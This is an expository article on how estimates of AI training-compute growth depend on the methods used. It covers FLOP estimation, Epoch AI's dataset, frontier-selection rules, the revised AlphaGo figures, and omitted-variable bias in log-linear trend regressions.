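# How Estimates of AI Compute Trends Depend on the Factors Included

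## What a compute-trend regression measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that training the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 took about 4.7e17 FLOP (4.7 × 10^17). It estimates that the language model Grok 4, released less than thirteen years later in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP, roughly a billion times as much.

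Researchers track this growth because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Regulators also have an interest in it, because it affects how many models will exceed a regulatory threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training takes more than 1e25 FLOP.

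Researchers usually measure growth in training compute by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope of this log-linear regression is the growth rate that appears in headlines. The calculation is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in the data and in deciding what to use the slope for.

### Where the compute figures come from

Developers rarely publish training compute, so most data points are estimates. The two main methods go back to *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Amodei and Hernandez.

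Counting operations starts from the model's design. A neural network consists largely of numerical weights, called parameters, and a language model learns by processing tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass the network computes its output, at a cost of about two operations per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the weights. It costs about twice as much, because each layer needs two calculations of that size, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out: one for the layer's own weights and one for the error signal that goes back to the layer before. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

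C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats.

The hardware method starts from the machines:

C = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second that the manufacturer lists for the number format in use. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so large training runs typically reach only 30–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

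Meta disclosed enough about Llama 2-70B, a language model from 2023, to apply both methods, and Epoch AI's *Records* gives both calculations. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so counting operations gives 6 × 7e10 × 2e12 = 8.4e23 FLOP. Training took 1,720,320 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second, which comes to 7.7e23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The two estimates differ by about 9%, or 0.04 orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten). At the current growth rate, frontier training compute grows by that much in under three weeks.

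Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically fall within a factor of two of each other, even when some inputs are guesses. The formula 6 × N × D fails for networks that reuse parameters, such as image models that apply the same weights across a whole picture. For mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, N must be the number of active parameters. The formula also leaves out operations added by long inputs, but this made little difference for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where the formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06e25.

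Epoch AI prefers counting operations where it can, since hardware estimates usually need an assumption about utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because it automatically accounts for unusual training procedures and does not require developers to reveal their architecture or dataset size. Where neither method is possible, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. Analysts then have to exclude those estimates from studies of how compute affects performance, because the reasoning would otherwise be circular.

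Epoch AI also grades its records by accuracy. It is 90% confident that a "Confident" figure is accurate to within a factor of 3, a "Likely" figure to within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" figure to within a factor of 31. GPT-4's figure is "Speculative" because it is based on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. A factor of 31 is about 1.5 OOM, or two years of growth at today's rate.

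Errors of that size need not distort a trend. If every estimate were twice the true value, the whole line would move up and the slope would stay the same. Errors that scatter evenly around the true values make the slope less precise without biasing it. An error that drifts with release date is more serious because it biases the slope. Assumptions about utilisation could introduce such an error. Among 22 frontier models with utilisation figures, Epoch AI found weak evidence that utilisation rose by about 1.1x per year. An analyst who estimated every model's compute from its hardware and assumed 30% utilisation throughout would miss such a rise, and would report true growth of 5x per year as about 4.5x.

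### Epoch AI's database

Most recent work on compute trends draws on one dataset. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) started it with 123 milestone systems. By late November 2026 the dataset held 3,731 models, but only 1,429 of them (38%) had a figure for training compute.

Many analyses use the subset of notable models, which numbered 1,128. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists the criteria, and a model needs to meet only one of them:

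- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher
- more than a million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance, typically on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance
- a judgement by Epoch AI's staff that the model is at least as notable as the others

These criteria have changed since 2024, when the citation threshold was 1,000 and training cost was not a criterion. A slope estimated in 2024 can therefore differ from one estimated in 2026 partly because the criteria differ. The cost criterion also selects models based on the same quantity whose growth the regression measures.

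Coverage is also uneven across years. In June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards and 131 from between 2010 and 2018. When only a model's release year is known, Epoch AI enters 1 July, so the recorded date can be off by up to six months.

### The equation and its units

The basic regression is

log10(C) = a + b·t + error

C is a model's training compute in FLOP, and t is its release date in years from a chosen starting point. The intercept a is the height of the line at that starting point, and the slope b is how many OOM the line rises per year. The error term is how far a model is above or below the line. Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

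Taking the logarithm of training compute turns constant percentage growth into a straight line. It also keeps the largest models from dominating the fit, since Grok 4 alone took more FLOP to train than all models from before 2020 combined.

Each year adds b to log10(C), which multiplies C by a growth factor of 10^b. With b = 0.7, the growth factor is 10^0.7 = 5.0 per year. Compute doubles when the line has risen by log10(2) = 0.301, so the doubling time is 0.301 / 0.7 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

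Rounding slopes to one decimal place in OOM can mislead. Sevilla and colleagues reported a slope of 0.7 OOM per year for all their models from 2010 to 2022, with a doubling time of 5.6 months. A slope of exactly 0.7 would give a doubling time of 5.2 months, so the unrounded slope was evidently nearer 0.645, or 4.4x per year rather than 5x. A slope rounded to 0.7 can represent anything from about 4.5x to 5.6x per year, so growth factors or doubling times are safer for comparing studies.

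### The current headline rates

Training compute for frontier language models has grown by 5x per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026. "Frontier" here means the top five models by training compute, though other analyses use different cutoffs. Compute on the trend line has risen by a factor of about 10,000 over the whole period.

Epoch AI's headline estimate is that compute for notable models of all kinds has grown 4.4x per year since 2010. The regression table below it gives 4.7x per year, based on 428 models.

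| Quantity | Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models since 2020 | 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| Training compute, notable models since 2010 | 4.4x | 0.64 | 5.6 months |
| Training compute, milestone models 1952–2010 | 1.5x | 0.17 | 21.3 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 0.40 | 9 months |

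The 4.4x and 5x figures describe different sets of systems, so the difference between them is not evidence that growth sped up in 2020. The 5x figure covers a handful of very large language models, while the 4.4x figure includes game-playing, vision and biology systems, many of them small. PeptideBERT, a 2023 biology model, used 4.9e16 FLOP, about a tenth of what AlexNet used eleven years earlier.

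### Residuals, factors and intervals

A residual is the vertical distance between one model and the fitted line. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model R1, with an estimated 4.0e24 FLOP. Eagle 2, a vision and language model from Nvidia and several universities, has the same date in the database and 4.7e22 FLOP. A regression on release date alone predicts the same compute for both, so their residuals differ by the full 1.9 OOM between them, which is nearly three years of trend growth. In the 428-model regression, the line accounts for 60% of the variation in log compute and the residuals for the other 40%.

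A factor is any variable other than release date that the analyst adds to explain some of that scatter. Domain is an obvious choice. The analyst could code language models as 1 and all other models as 0, and include that variable in the equation with its own coefficient. The coefficient would be the average gap, in OOM, between language models and other models released on the same date. Adding the variable would also change the meaning of the slope b, and often its value.

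A confidence interval shows how far the estimated slope might be from the true one. For the 428 models, the 90% interval is 4.3x to 5.2x per year. Epoch AI calculated it from the slope's standard error, a formula-based measure of how much the slope would vary between samples. If its assumptions hold, this method should capture the true growth rate in 90% of repeated samples. The interval applies only to the slope, so the next model may still fall 1 or 2 orders of magnitude from the line. For the 5x headline figure, Epoch AI gives a wider 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

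The bootstrap gives an interval without that formula. The analyst draws models at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then refits the line, records the slope and repeats the procedure hundreds of times. Epoch AI did this 500 times with 63 frontier models released since 2018. The median growth rate was 4.2x per year, and the middle 80% of the results lay between 3.7x and 4.6x.

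### Three uses of one slope

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) divides data science into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which concerns what would have happened if the world had been different. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) warns that researchers often confuse explanation with prediction and assume that a model good at one will be good at the other. People can easily confuse these tasks when they study compute trends too, because they use the same number to answer at least three questions.

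A compute-trend regression can measure how compute grew in a described set of systems. The basic regression is enough for this, as long as any bias in the compute estimates does not drift over time and a straight line fits reasonably well. The result applies only to that set, so Epoch AI's 2024 estimates of 4.1x per year for notable models since 2010 and 9.5x per year for notable language models since June 2017 can both be correct.

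A regression can also measure how compute grew with other things held equal. Language models started small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020, so a slope for all models together combines growth within each domain with changes in the mix of domains. Adding domain as a factor separates the two, at least in part. The new slope compares models of the same kind at different dates, but it is still only descriptive. Claiming that a company's entry or a new export rule *caused* faster growth requires further assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. A close fit cannot replace those assumptions, since, as *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) states, "High predictive accuracy does not identify a causal effect".

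A forecast of compute growth depends on which models the regression includes. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended a baseline of 4–5x per year, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups. It checked this rate by extrapolating from GPT-3, which took 3e23 FLOP in May 2020. The extrapolation gives 4e25 to 8e25 FLOP for the largest model by December 2023, and the actual largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, took an estimated 5e25. However, the data behind the 4–5x figure already included Gemini Ultra, which weakens the check. Using only models from before GPT-3's release, Epoch AI got 3.2x per year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extrapolating at those rates gives roughly 2e25 and 3e26 FLOP for the end of 2023, which are a factor of about fifteen apart, with Gemini Ultra between them.

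A forecast also assumes that the causes of past growth will continue. Epoch AI estimates that longer training times account for about a third of the scaling since 2018, and that runs will reach an economic limit of around nine months by about 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but the computing power of new chips is growing at only 2.5x per year. To keep growing at 5x per year, the largest runs would have to use an ever larger share of the world's supply or use it much more efficiently, and the slope does not show how long they could do that.

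## Which AI systems are counted

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers published estimates of the doubling time of training compute of 3.4 months, 5.6 months and more than two years. They estimated the compute of individual systems in similar ways, and disagreed mostly because they counted different systems over different years.

### The disagreement of 2018 to 2022

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez fitted a line to 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind released in December 2017. On that line, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5x per year. They chose systems that were well known, had enough published detail and "used a lot of compute for their time". An appendix lists important results that needed only modest compute, but they left those out of the fit.

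Three years later, that growth seemed to have stopped. *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) covered only the largest training runs and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system from 2017. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a model trained with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3.

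Estimates from larger datasets fell in between. *Transformative AI and Compute* reported a doubling time of 6.2 months for 45 systems, and Sevilla and colleagues found 5.6 months for 98.

| Analysis | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5x |
| Lyzhov | largest runs only | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 1.4x |
| *Transformative AI and Compute* | 45 | 2012 to mid-2021 | 6.2 months | 3.8x |
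| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4x |

Sevilla and colleagues refitted their own data over matching periods to find out why their result differed from OpenAI's. They also split the models into "large-scale" systems, which used far more compute than others of their time, and "regular-scale" systems. The large-scale group begins in September 2015.

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
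|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 3.0 months |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 8.7 months |
| Whole period | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | 10.7 months |

Over OpenAI's period, a sample twice the size gives a doubling time of 3.7 months (95% interval 2.8 to 6.2), close to OpenAI's 3.4. The choice of years therefore explains most of the gap. In a summary of the paper, Sevilla and colleagues suggested that many analyses based on OpenAI's had been biased towards fast growth by about a factor of two. But their own refit suggests that the 3.4-month figure described 2012 to 2017 about as well as the data of the time allowed, and that the mistake was only in extending it beyond those years.

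The paper also argues that separating out the large-scale models would be enough to explain the difference, but the figures only partly support this. Without those models, the doubling time for 2012 to 2017 rises from 3.7 to 4.5 months, which closes about half of the gap to 5.7 months when measured in orders of magnitude per year.

In the column for all models, compute doubled every 3.7 months in the earlier period and every 4.5 months in the later one, yet every 5.7 months over the two together. This can happen because the two trend lines do not meet. The earlier line ends near 1e21 FLOP in December 2017, and the later one starts near 5e19, about twenty times lower. A single line fitted through both periods includes that drop, so it is flatter than either. The drop came from a change in the mix of systems, not from developers cutting their training runs by a factor of twenty. The later period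 has twice as many models in fewer years, many of them small, while the earlier one ends with DeepMind's very large Go systems.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred to describe the data as two trends, with large-scale models splitting off in late 2015 and then growing more slowly. They argued that this fitted the years after 2017 better and matched a sharp rise in what companies were willing to spend on a single system. But they were not confident in the distinction, which depends on the criterion for calling a model large.

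### Rules for choosing frontier models

The narrowest rule counts only models that used more compute than every earlier model. Sevilla and colleagues tried this but advised against relying on it, because a few unusually large projects can dominate the resulting trend. In a 2023 analysis of Epoch AI's data, Lohn loosened the rule to include models within 10% of the previous record.

For their main results, Sevilla and colleagues used a Z-score, which compares each model with others from about the same time:

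z = (log10(C) − mean of log10(C) for nearby models) / standard deviation for nearby models

A model counted as large-scale if its z was at least 0.76. This threshold is misleadingly precise, because the researchers first picked out the large models by eye from a plot, then chose a value that reproduced their selection. They also tested other thresholds. Lowering the cutoff to 0.54 raised the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32 and lengthened their doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months, a small change next to a 95% interval of 7.6 to 21.9 months. The researchers also dropped models with a z below −2, which removed 5 of the 123 systems, but by default they kept outliers on the high side because they wanted to study those models.

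In 2024, Epoch AI switched to a running top N rule, with N set at 10, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest at its release. Epoch AI considered this rule simpler and less sensitive to outliers and low-compute models. The switch also changed the estimated trend a great deal. All three estimates below use the same database and cover 2010 to May 2024.

| Models counted | Growth per year | 90% interval |
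|---|---|---|
| Top 10 at release | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| All notable models | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Z-score above 0.76 | 3.7x | 3.4x to 4.0x |

Two trend lines meant to describe the largest models, one growing at 5.3x per year and the other at 3.7x, diverge by a factor of about 180 over the whole period.

A likely reason is that the Z-score rule keeps a roughly constant share of models, while the top-10 rule keeps a fixed number. If log compute followed a normal distribution, a Z-score cutoff of 0.76 would keep about 22% of models at any date. Epoch AI's current table has 5 models from 2010 and 54 from 2024, so competition for the top 10 has grown. Models with fairly ordinary compute could make the top 10 in the early years, but only those with extremely high compute can now. The top-10 line therefore starts closer to the middle of the field and ends at its upper edge, which accounts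 for some of its slope.

### What selecting on compute does to the fit

All of these rules select on the outcome, because a model's training compute determines whether it is included in a regression meant to describe training compute.

Counting only the largest models need not bias the slope. Suppose models scatter evenly around a rising line and the analyst keeps only those at least one order of magnitude above it. The fitted line moves up, but its slope stays the same because the cutoff rises at the same rate as the trend. The slope becomes biased when the cutoff moves relative to the trend. With a fixed cutoff, such as 1e23 FLOP, only exceptional early models qualify but many ordinary recent ones do, so the fitted line is too flat. Selecting a running top N tends to make the line too steep, because the cutoff rises further above the typical model as releases become more frequent.

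When more models are released each year, the largest tends to be further above the trend, even if no developer scales faster. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI reports a mean squared error of 3.27 when it predicts notable models from the trend, which implies a typical scatter of about 1.8 orders of magnitude. If the scatter were normal, the largest of 5 models would be on average 1.2 standard deviations above the trend, and the largest of 54 would be 2.3 above it. Going from 5 to 54 models a year over 14 years would therefore add 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, so if typical models grew 4.1x per year, the largest model of each year would grow 5.7x. This overstates the effect because the real scatter has a longer tail below the trend than above it. Even so, more frequent releases could account for much of the difference between 4.1x and 5.3x.

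The top-10 figure can still correctly describe how the largest runs grew, which is what matters for many purposes, but it is weak evidence of how fast a typical developer increased its compute.

Selecting only frontier models also makes the fit look tighter. The mean squared error falls from 3.27 to 0.74, but much of that drop is automatic because the selection rule excludes every model far below the frontier.

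Epoch AI tested whether the choice of N matters by refitting the trend with every value from 5 to 20. The growth rate stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x per year, which suggests that the depth of the cutoff matters little. However, the sixteen fits are far from independent, because any model in the top 5 at its release was also in the top 20, and each sample contains all the smaller ones. An error in the estimate for GPT-4 would affect every fit in the same direction, as would the growing competition for the fixed number of places in each top N. Comparing models ranked 1 to 5 with those ranked 6 to 20 would be a stricter test, because the two groups would have no models in common. Varying N also does not test whether a running top N is the right kind of rule, and switching to it from the Z-score changed the estimate by more than five times the whole range across N.

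### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing systems DeepMind published in 2017, have influenced these estimates more than any other systems. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, they were the first to exceed 1e23 FLOP and used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model.

Epoch AI left both out of its preferred frontier estimate in 2024 because it considered them untypical of modern machine learning and because most of their compute went on simulating games to produce training data. Leaving them out raises the estimate of recent growth. In fits that allow the growth rate to change once, frontier compute has grown by 4.2x per year since about 2018 without the two systems and by 3.3x with them. The choice makes almost no difference to a single trend line fitted from 2010 to 2024, which gives growth of 5.30x per year without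 them and 5.26x with them.

The formula for the slope explains why the same two points can matter so much in one fit and so little in another:

b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄) × log10(Cᵢ) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

Raising model i's log compute by δ changes the slope by (tᵢ − t̄) × δ / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)², where tᵢ is the model's release date and t̄ is the average release date. A model released near the average date hardly changes the slope, however large it is, while one released near either end of the period can change it substantially. In OpenAI's data, AlphaGo Zero was near the end and made growth look faster. In the 2024 data, both systems are well inside the period, so they barely affect the slope of a single line. If the line is allowed to bend, they raise it just where the recent segment begins, which makes that segment less steep.

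The set of record-setters changes differently, because removing one model can change which others qualify. Among models from 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues counted 7 record-setters with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included and 9 without them, so four other models must have qualified once the pair was removed. Those four had used more compute than every earlier model except one or both of the AlphaGo models.

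In Epoch AI's current table, four systems between late 2017 and early 2020 would have set successive compute records if the AlphaGo pair were left out: the image model ResNeXt-101 (8.7e21 FLOP), Nvidia's Megatron-BERT (2.2e22), Google's T5-11B (3.3e22) and DeepMind's AlphaStar (1.1e23). With AlphaGo Zero included at 2e23 FLOP, none of the four would have set a record, and the next record would have been GPT-3's.

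In the 2022 paper, removing the pair shortened the doubling time for record-setters from 8.5 to 7.5 months, although its text gives the longer figure as about a year. The removal had a much greater effect on the uncertainty, lowering the upper end of the 95% interval for the slope from 1.6 OOM per year (40x) to 0.6 OOM per year (4x).

### The revised AlphaGo estimates

Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20 FLOP, AlphaGo Master at 3.4e20 and GPT-3 at 3.1e23. Lyzhov's estimate that GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero therefore implied about 2.1e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, over 300 times the current figure. By these figures, neither AlphaGo system set a compute record, because Google's translation system GNMT had already used 6.6e21 FLOP in September 2016.

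The change came after the 2024 analysis, which still treated both systems as extreme outliers. Epoch AI's *Changelog*, with entries up to July 2025, does not explain it. The most likely explanation is a difference in what counts as training. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, running its network many times to choose each move, and then adjusting the network on positions from those games. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces Epoch AI's definition of training compute, which lets staff calculate it from hardware time or from "backpropagation gradient updates", the steps that adjust the network. The second method leaves out the compute AlphaGo Zero used to play the games.

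DeepMind's published details support this explanation. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that the full version of AlphaGo Zero trained a network of 40 residual blocks on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. Each block has two layers with 256 filters, so one forward pass takes about 3.4e10 FLOP. Tripling that to include the backward pass and multiplying by 6.3 billion positions gives 6.5e20 FLOP, the same as the figure in the table.

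Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* already had the same wording for this definition by early 2024, when the larger estimates were still in use. Including self-play and leaving it out are both defensible. Self-play occupies chips just as gradient updates do, so an analyst who wants to know how much hardware the largest projects needed should include it. An analyst comparing AlphaGo Zero with language models trained on human writing might leave it out, since nobody counts the effort of producing that writing. Mixing the two approaches is a problem because a hardware-based estimate normally includes self-play and a count of gradient updates does not. The choice of method alone can therefore change the estimate for a game-playing system by more than two orders of magnitude.

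The revised figures still show rapid growth in compute up to 2016, but not its continuation into 2017. OpenAI reported a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, whereas the current table gives 1,400-fold. In the four years from AlexNet to GNMT, however, compute still rose 14,000-fold, doubling every 3.5 months. If OpenAI's 15 systems were evenly spaced in time, lowering only AlphaGo Zero's compute estimate by a factor of 300 would lengthen the fitted doubling time from 3.4 to about 4.0 months.

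The slowdown that Lyzhov found changes more when an enormous 2017 system is excluded. GNMT then holds the record before this period, and compute for the largest model rises 47-fold from there to GPT-3's release in May 2020, doubling about every 8 months. That growth is slower than before 2016 but far from stopping.

The slow growth of large-scale models in the 2022 paper is also doubtful, because the estimates for two of its earliest and highest points have since been lowered. For the 2024 estimates, the revised AlphaGo Zero ranks fifth at its release and AlphaGo Master tenth, so both would still enter the top-10 sample but neither would stand out. This favours the 4.2x figure over 3.3x, but many other entries have also changed, so only a new fit could give the exact rate.

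### Missing and imputed compute

Epoch AI's regression leaves out models without a compute estimate. Its table for notable models ends in September 2025 and includes no Gemini model after Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) and no Claude model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), although Google and Anthropic have released newer models. If the missing models are larger than those included, the trend line is too low at its recent end and underestimates growth.

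Missing small models bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to meet its criteria for notability or to have public documentation. Recent small models are especially likely to be missing, because a small academic model usually has to qualify through citations, which take years to build up, whereas an expensive commercial model can qualify immediately through its cost or number of users. Sevilla and colleagues had the same problem in 2022 and chose models from 2020 onwards by judgement, so their selection rule changed partway through the period they were measuring.

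The effect appears large in the current table. Of the 64 models from 2023, 24 were trained with less than 1e22 FLOP. Of the 54 models from 2024, only 6 fall below 4.4e22 FLOP, which is the same limit raised by 4.4x to allow for a year of growth. Some of this drop may be real. But if small models from 2024 have yet to be added, the recent end of the trend line is currently too high, and the slope for all notable models is too steep.

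Collecting more data would not necessarily solve this. Sevilla and colleagues reasoned that adding less-cited papers evenly across the years would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope. But obscure recent papers are easier to find than obscure old ones, so a wider search could lower the later end of the line and make growth look slower. They expected this effect for the period before 2010, but thought a wider search would make growth in recent years look faster, because smaller models in their data had been growing faster than the largest ones.

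Some training runs count more than once. Nvidia released three versions of its NVLM 72B model on the same day in October 2024, and the table lists each at 3.0e24 FLOP. Epoch AI counts a base model's pretraining compute toward every model built on it, so Nvidia's adaptation of a Llama model is listed at 7.9e24 FLOP, the same as Meta's Llama 3-70B. The *Epoch Database Guide* allowed for leaving smaller members of a model family out of statistical analysis to avoid giving one design too much weight, but the current table includes both the 7-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Repeats like these give extra weight to developers that release many variants, and they make the sample look larger than it is.

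When Epoch AI infers undisclosed compute from benchmark scores, it fits a curve to the scores and compute of models with known compute, then uses the curve to convert the undisclosed model's score into a compute estimate. Epoch AI also used scores to find candidates in its search for models above 1e25 FLOP, looking on Chinese leaderboards for models that ranked above others known to be just under the threshold. A high score could therefore bring a model into the data and also determine its compute figure. A model that performed well for its compute would be more likely to be included, and its compute figure would be too high.

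Imputed values can also bias the slope. Training methods improve, so a newer model may reach a given score with less compute than an older one. A curve based on older models would then overstate the newer model's compute, and the error would be larger for later releases. Epoch AI reduces this risk by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. To estimate compute for leading language models from 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

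Analysts can refit the trend without the imputed values because the database records how staff obtained each figure. Our World in Data uses the same records to separate compute that developers reported from compute that Epoch AI estimated. If the slope changes when the imputed models are left out, the analyst still has to work out whether the imputed values were wrong or whether the companies that disclose less were growing at a different rate.

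## What happens to the slope when a factor is added

Adding a factor to a compute-trend regression can change the estimated growth rate as much as changing the sample does, even though every system stays in the data. How much the estimate changes depends on how strongly the factor is related to compute and how fast the factor changes over time.

### The omitted-variable formula

Statisticians call the regression of log compute on release date alone the short regression. The long regression adds a factor F:

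log10(C) = a + b·t + g·F + e

F may have a trend of its own, which another straight-line fit can measure:

F = c + d·t + u

Replacing F in the long regression with this expression gives

log10(C) = (a + g·c) + (b + g·d)·t + (g·u + e)

Least squares always produces residuals that are uncorrelated with the variables in the regression. Both e and u are therefore uncorrelated with release date, and so is their combination in the last bracket. The only straight line in t whose residuals average zero and have that property is the short regression, so its slope must be b + g·d:

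short slope = long slope + (effect of the factor) × (slope of the factor on time)

The long slope, b, is the yearly rise in compute, in OOM, among systems with the same value of F. The effect of the factor, g, is the gap in log compute between systems released on the same date whose values of F differ by one unit. This gap is customarily called an effect, but it need not be causal. The slope of the factor on time, d, is how much the average value of F changes per year.

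The short and long slopes are equal if either g or d is zero. For example, country of origin could have a large effect on compute, but adding it would not change the estimated growth rate if each country's share of releases stayed constant. If g and d have the same sign, leaving the factor out makes growth look faster. If they have opposite signs, as when small specialised models become more common, leaving it out makes growth look slower.

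Economists call this the omitted-variable bias formula. Ding (2024) proves it by algebra alone in *Linear Model and Extensions*, so it holds in any sample. But all three regressions must use the same systems, which is easy to overlook with compute data because developers disclose some facts far less often than others. If an analyst adds cluster size and the software drops every system whose cluster size is unknown, the new slope reflects a different sample as well as a new factor. Refitting the short regression on the remaining systems separates the two changes.

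### An invented example

Suppose a dataset gains ten AI systems a year for five years, some academic and some industrial. The numbers in this example are invented. Compute grows by 0.5 OOM per year within each type, industrial systems use 2 OOM more than academic ones from the same year, and the industrial share rises by 10 percentage points a year. The compute columns below are in log10 FLOP.

| Year | Academic systems | Industrial systems | Industrial share | Average of all systems |
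|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 30% | 20.6 |
| 1 | 20.5 | 22.5 | 40% | 21.3 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 23.0 | 50% | 22.0 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 23.5 | 60% | 22.7 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 24.0 | 70% | 23.4 |

The average rises by 0.7 OOM per year, although neither type grows that fast. The formula gives the same result, 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. Growth is therefore 5.0x per year without the factor and 3.2x with it.

Both figures are correct. Compute grew 5.0x for the average system in the dataset, where the average is taken over logarithms, and 3.2x among systems from the same type of organisation. A university group that wants to know whether it is keeping up with other universities needs the 3.2x figure.

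The choice matters more the further ahead a forecast goes. The industrial share is 70% in year 4 and cannot pass 100%, so the change in the mix can add to growth for only three more years. Extending the pooled line to year 14 gives 30.4, but by then every system is industrial and industrial systems are at 29.0, so the extrapolation is too high by a factor of 25.

*Partial Time Regressions as Compared with Individual Trends* (Frisch and Waugh, 1933) discussed this problem using sugar consumption, which had risen partly because prices had fallen. If prices could not fall much further, extending the old consumption trend would mislead. Frisch and Waugh proposed forecasting each factor separately and combining the forecasts using the long regression. They also showed that if each factor's forecast just extends its own past trend, the result is identical to extending the short regression, so the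 method helps only when the forecaster knows something else about a factor, such as the 100% limit on a share.

### What is left of compute and what is left of time

The long slope can also come from a procedure that shows what "holding a factor constant" means in practice:

1. Regress release date on the factor and keep the residuals, which are what is left of time.
2. Regress log compute on the factor and keep the residuals, which are what is left of compute.
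3. Regress what is left of compute on what is left of time.

The slope in the last step is exactly b, by the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem. Frisch and Waugh proved the theorem for time trends, to settle a dispute over whether economists should remove the trend from each series or include time as a variable. They showed that the two methods always give the same coefficients. Michael Lovell extended the result to other kinds of factor in 1963.

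In the invented example, the first two steps subtract each type's average. The average release date is year 1.6 for academic systems and year 2.4 for industrial ones, and the average log compute is 20.8 and 23.2. An academic system from year 4 is therefore 2.4 years later than the academic average and 1.2 OOM above it, while an industrial system from year 4 is 1.6 years later than the industrial average and 0.8 OOM above it. Both comparisons give a slope of 0.5 OOM per year. Subtracting the averages removes the 2 OOM gap between the types and the effect of the changing mix.

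As Ding notes, getting the right slope requires subtracting each organisation type's average release date from the dates, but subtracting its average compute from the compute values is optional. An analyst who adjusts only compute and plots it against the original dates gets 0.46 OOM per year instead of 0.5. This slope is 8% too low because organisation type accounts for 8% of the variation in release dates. If a factor accounted for 90% of that variation, the same mistake would make the slope ten times too small.

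An example with seven observations in Frisch and Waugh's paper shows how much coefficients can change when a variable is added. Regressing y on time alone gives a slope of −2.143 per time step. Adding another variable, x, changes the slope on time to −2.852. The formula accounts for the difference, since x has a coefficient of 0.484 and rises by 1.464 per time step: −2.852 + 0.484 × 1.464 = −2.143. The coefficient on x also changes sign, from −1.24 without time in the regression to +0.48 with it.

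Frisch and Waugh required that a factor depart from its own straight-line trend, and that these departures be more than noise. If a factor rises by exactly the same amount every year, no variation in release date remains once the factor is accounted for, and no method can divide the growth in compute between the factor and the passage of time.

### Changes in composition and confounders

Whether a factor belongs in the regression depends on how it is connected to date and compute, and on what the analyst wants to know. The algebra cannot determine this because it is the same for every factor.

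Adding a factor for whether a system is academic or industrial controls for changes in the mix of the two. This helps if the question is about growth among similar systems, or if the mix changed only because of how people collected the data, as may have happened in the 2022 dataset of Sevilla and colleagues. But it can mislead if the analyst also wants to measure the effect of the changing mix. If companies replaced universities as the main builders of AI systems, that shift contributed to the growth in the field's compute, and the 3.2x estimate excludes it.

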